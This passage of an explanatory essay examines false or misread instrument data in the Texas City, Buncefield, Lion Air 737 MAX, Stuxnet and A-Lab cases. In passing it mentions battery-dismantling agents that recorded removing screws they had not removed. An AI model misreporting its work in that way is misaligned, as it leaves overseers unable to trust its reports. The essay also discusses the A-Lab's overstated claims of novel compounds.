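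The operator had reason to believe the falling level reading, since he expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up. An ordinary automatic controller might have prevented the accident even with the same faulty sensor. The written procedure called for a controller to hold the level at 50%, so with a reading of 78% or more, it would have kept the outlet valve open. The operator had closed the valve by hand after a misunderstanding about which storage tanks were full.

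### The mass balance at two sites

The flow meters could have exposed the false level. At 10:10 about 20,000 barrels a day were entering the tower, or 132 cubic metres an hour. The tower was 3.8 metres wide, with a cross-section of about 11.3 square metres, so with the outlet shut the level would rise by

132 / 11.3 ≈ 11.7 metres an hour.

The liquid level was about 4 metres when the feed resumed at 9:51. This simple calculation gives a level of 20.6 metres by 11:16, close to the CSB's figure of 20 metres.

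The outflow meter was also faulty, showing about 4,100 barrels a day leaving when there was probably no flow. Even if that reading had been correct, the level should have risen by 9.3 metres an hour and passed through the sensor's whole range in ten minutes. A mass balance would therefore have revealed a serious problem despite the faulty meter.

It wouldn't have identified the cause. The operator thought some of the liquid was filling pipes and heat exchangers, not knowing the night shift had already filled them. That explanation became less believable with time. By 11:16 the two flow meters implied that about 149 cubic metres had stayed in the system, a quarter of the tower's volume.

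The control system showed inflow and outflow on separate screens and did not calculate the difference, and the startup procedure didn't include this calculation. The CSB notes that Britain's Health and Safety Executive had recommended overview screens with mass balances after explosions at a plant in Milford Haven in 1994, where operators lacked the same information.

A mass balance calculated just before the tower overflowed could have given false reassurance. Shortly after 13:02, more liquid was leaving the tower than entering, so the total mass was falling. But the liquid expanded as it got hotter, and the level kept rising until it overflowed. The outgoing liquid contributed to the rise by warming the incoming feed in a heat exchanger.

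At the Buncefield fuel depot north of London, supervisors couldn't have made a proper balance from their screens. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, a report by the British regulators for major accident hazards, describes how petrol was flowing into a tank that could hold 6,000 cubic metres on 11 December 2005. At 03:05 the gauge stuck and the displayed level stopped changing. Petrol was arriving at 550 cubic metres an hour, about 9% of the tank's capacity. According to Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006), the tank should have been full by 05:20. By 05:37 it was overflowing, and at about 06:01 the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people.

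The supervisors had no access to the pipeline data, so they couldn't see whether fuel was flowing or how fast. Shortly before the explosion the flow rose to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. The Competent Authority also notes that a tank could be supplying road tankers while it was being filled, which made it harder to work out the inflow from the tank's level.

Some supervisors had brought in a small alarm clock, partly to remind them when a tank was nearly full. This check was crude, but it would still work if the gauge stuck. Later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when the level and the filling data did not match.

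### Backups that had already failed

The stuck gauge at Buncefield also disabled three alarms, because all of them used its reading. The separate high-level switch should still have sounded an alarm and closed the valves. Its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position, but the maintenance contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, so they left it off. After a test, the unlocked lever could stay in or fall into a position where the switch did not work.

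Texas City also had a separate switch, set to sound an alarm at 2.4 metres, but its worn, misaligned parts had probably jammed. About ten hours before the explosion, the night shift filled the tower to a reading of 99%. The alarm should have sounded at about 78%, so either the switch or the level reading had to be wrong. Nobody noticed, because the operators didn't know the switch's setting. The day operator then took the lack of an alarm as confirmation that the level was falling.

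A third alarm, on the drum that received liquid from the relief valves, had passed its tests even though it probably couldn't work. Its float had a hole and was full of liquid, so it would not have risen properly on its own. Technicians tested the alarm every six months, usually by pushing the float up with a rod. The manufacturer recommended raising the liquid level instead, which would have tested the float as well as the switch.

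These sensors and switches failed in different ways, but poor maintenance affected all of them. At Texas City, leaking isolation valves had prevented technicians from repairing the level sensor and probably from cleaning the glass tube that should have shown the level directly. Much of this was missing from the records, because maintenance staff had closed work orders for the tower's alarm switch without completing the repairs, and a supervisor had initialled the alarm checks as complete although most of the alarms remained untested. Staff recorded these false successes much as the battery-dismantling agents recorded removing screws that they had not removed.

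At Buncefield, the tank's gauge had stuck 14 times in about 100 days. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again, and they didn't always log the fault. If the gauge stuck at that rate all year, or about 50 times, a backup switch that was out of action only 1% of the time would still be unavailable during one of those faults about once every two years. Usually this would be harmless because the tank would not be close to full, but a gauge that sticks about once a week needs repair even if it has a backup.

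The screen at Buncefield also had a red emergency "stop" button that was supposed to close the valves on the tanks. Nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors didn't know this.

### Automatic control with one faulty sensor

False readings led people not to act at Texas City and Buncefield, whereas on the Boeing 737 MAX a false reading led software to act when it should not have. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board, according to the ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*.

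The aircraft had two sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. Too large an angle can cause a stall. A system called MCAS automatically pushed the nose down when it calculated that the angle was too large. A summary of the Indonesian investigation, KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), states that MCAS received its data from only one sensor, which was faulty, and that the manufacturer had not disclosed the system. The previous flight had similar problems, but its crew reported them incompletely and mechanics did not fix the fault.

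The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) lists further findings, including failures in certification and errors by pilots and mechanics, so the sensor was not the only cause. The article adds that MCAS was implicated in the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX in March 2019.

Feedback makes this kind of fault especially dangerous. Suppose the true angle is 3° and the sensor reads 20° too high. Lowering the nose by a few degrees brings the reading from 23° to perhaps 18°, which is still far too high, so the software keeps pushing the nose down. The reading returns to normal only once the true angle is far too low.

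A disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is faulty, but a system like MCAS can respond by no longer intervening and leaving the pilots in control. The controller of a reactor that needs constant cooling wouldn't have a similar option, because doing nothing is also dangerous there. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Boeing redesigned MCAS to use both sensors. It also mentions problems with the alert that should have warned crews of a disagreement.

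Other instruments could have provided a third estimate. In still air with the wings level,

angle of attack ≈ pitch angle − climb angle.

If an aircraft's nose points 5° above the horizon and it climbs at 10 metres per second while flying at 150 metres per second, its climb angle is about 3.8° and its angle of attack about 1.2°. A sensor reading of 20° would be clearly inconsistent with that estimate. Wind and errors in the measured airspeed make the estimate less precise, but it could still reveal an error that large.

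### False readings on the operators' screens

Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers identified in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant while operators saw normal readings. Most of what is publicly known about it comes from those researchers, because there is no public official report comparable to those on the other incidents.

The false information entered between the centrifuges and the screens, so this could happen even with working sensors. More sensors on the same network would have had the same weakness. A vibration sensor or microphone with its own display, outside that network, might have shown that the centrifuges were running abnormally.

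### Correct data and a disputed conclusion

An AI system drew the disputed conclusion at the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) describe how machine-learning models chose recipes for new compounds and robots mixed and heated the powders. Other models then identified the product by X-ray diffraction, in which the regularly spaced atoms of a crystal scatter X-rays into a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. The researchers reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

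In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues concluded that none of the materials was new. They objected to how the software interpreted the X-ray data, not to the instrument.

The interpretation relied on Rietveld refinement, which calculates the pattern that a proposed crystal would produce and adjusts the proposal until that pattern closely matches the measured one. A close match doesn't prove the proposal right, because different crystals can produce the same pattern. A proposed crystal with lower symmetry also has more numbers to adjust, so it can fit better even when it is wrong. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone who reports a new material has to show that it explains the data better than known compounds and mixtures of them.

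The most common problem concerned the order of the atoms. A prediction may give two metals separate positions in a crystal, while in a known material with the same ingredients the metals may share those positions at random. The ordered version can produce additional X-ray peaks, but X-rays may not distinguish metals with almost the same number of electrons. Leeman and colleagues thought that about two thirds of the reported successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds.

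Measuring the chemical composition can rule out some alternatives, but in a mixed powder it gives only an average, and an ordered and a disordered crystal can have the same composition. Neutron diffraction can sometimes tell these crystals apart because neutrons scatter off atomic nuclei instead of electrons.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) gives the laboratory researchers' response to the criticism. The researchers analysed the diffraction patterns again by hand, and reviewers assessed the new analysis. It confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and left four undecided, because diffraction alone could not settle them. The researchers also removed a compound mistakenly included in the training data. They explained that by "novel" they had meant new to the lab's prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They replaced "novel" with "inorganic" in the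 paper's title, which was originally *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*.

The correction settles much of the dispute over novelty in the critics' favour. The dispute over identification is harder to judge, partly because the two sides count successes differently. The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if it produces either an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target. The lab can therefore count a known disordered material as a success even though its critics see nothing new in it. By its own definition, the lab made 36 of 57 targets, or 63%.

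A wrong identification that counted as a success would also have ended the search for better recipes, because the lab stopped looking once it judged that the target made up more than half of the product.

### Sorting the cases by cause

*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the conditions an automated experiment was told to create, those it created and those its instruments observed. It also treats the step from the record to a claim as a separate source of error. The same distinctions help to sort the cases in this section.

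| Cause | What people or software read | What was true | What could have exposed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The display showed a command (Three Mile Island) | Valve closed | Valve open | Temperature of the drain pipe |
| The sensor was beyond its range and wrongly calibrated (Texas City) | Low, falling level | Tower almost full | Inflow minus outflow |
| The sensor was stuck (Buncefield) | Constant level | Tank filling up | Pipeline flow and a clock |
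| Software relied on one faulty sensor (737 MAX) | Angle of attack too high | Angle lower than the reading | The second sensor |
| Somebody falsified the readings (Stuxnet) | Normal operation | Centrifuges suffering damage | An instrument outside the network |
| The data fitted several explanations (A-Lab) | New compound | Often a known compound, according to Leeman and colleagues | Tests against known compounds, and other types of measurement |

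The causes need different remedies. A more accurate sensor would not have helped at Three Mile Island, where the light correctly showed the command, or at the A-Lab, where the diffraction data were sound. A duplicate of the Texas City sensor, with the same range and calibration, would also have shown the level falling. At Buncefield, a second, working gauge would have been enough.

Xu and colleagues point out that a single reward score mixes different failures. The score falls both when a robot carries out an experiment wrongly and when the experiment was a poor choice, so it doesn't show what to repair. An AI controller that receives only a score would also have difficulty telling which failure occurred. To find the cause, engineers need separate records of commands, raw readings and conclusions.

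### What accident reports leave out

Investigators study disasters much more closely than days when the same wrong reading did no harm, so their reports are good evidence of how a failure can happen but poor evidence of how often it does. Suppose workers fill a tank 10,000 times, and the gauge is faulty for 200 of those fillings. Ten fillings end in an overflow, nine of them with a faulty gauge. Reports on the overflows would show a faulty gauge in 90% of cases, but a faulty gauge led to an overflow only 4.5% of the time. The fault is still very dangerous, since only one of the other 9,800 fillings ended in an overflow, but calculating these rates requires records of the uneventful fillings.

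According to records from Texas City, the liquid rose above the sensor's range in 15 of 19 startups between April 2000 and March 2005, including the last one, which was the only one that ended in an explosion. These numbers alone don't show that the high level was dangerous, because an explosion in a randomly chosen startup would have had a 79% chance of falling among those 15. The evidence that overfilling caused the explosion comes from the physics and the timeline.

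Hindsight also makes it easy to find a reading that contradicted the others. Suppose a plant has 100 independent readings and each looks abnormal 1% of the time for harmless reasons. On an ordinary day, the chance that at least one looks abnormal at any given moment is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A warning that seems obvious after an accident may have appeared many times before. One of Texas City's high-level alarms did work, sounding at 3:09 a.m. and staying on until the explosion. But the level had exceeded that alarm's limit 65 times over the 19 startups, and operators expected it to. Anyone who proposes a new check after an accident should therefore test how often it would have raised an alarm on uneventful days.

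Accident reports probably also understate how useful second sensors are, because when a second sensor reveals a fault in time, there is usually no disaster to investigate. The A-Lab case became public because its results were prominent enough for other chemists to check. Less prominent automated laboratories may have made similar mistakes that nobody has looked for.

Near misses could fill part of this gap if companies recorded them consistently. Before the Texas City explosion, the same vent stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents, and the refinery's owners had investigated only two of them as safety incidents. Managers also had access to the computer records of earlier startups, but engineers and supervisors told the CSB they didn't know about the deviations. A mass balance on the records of every startup, including those that ended well, would have shown how often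 the level reading was wrong.
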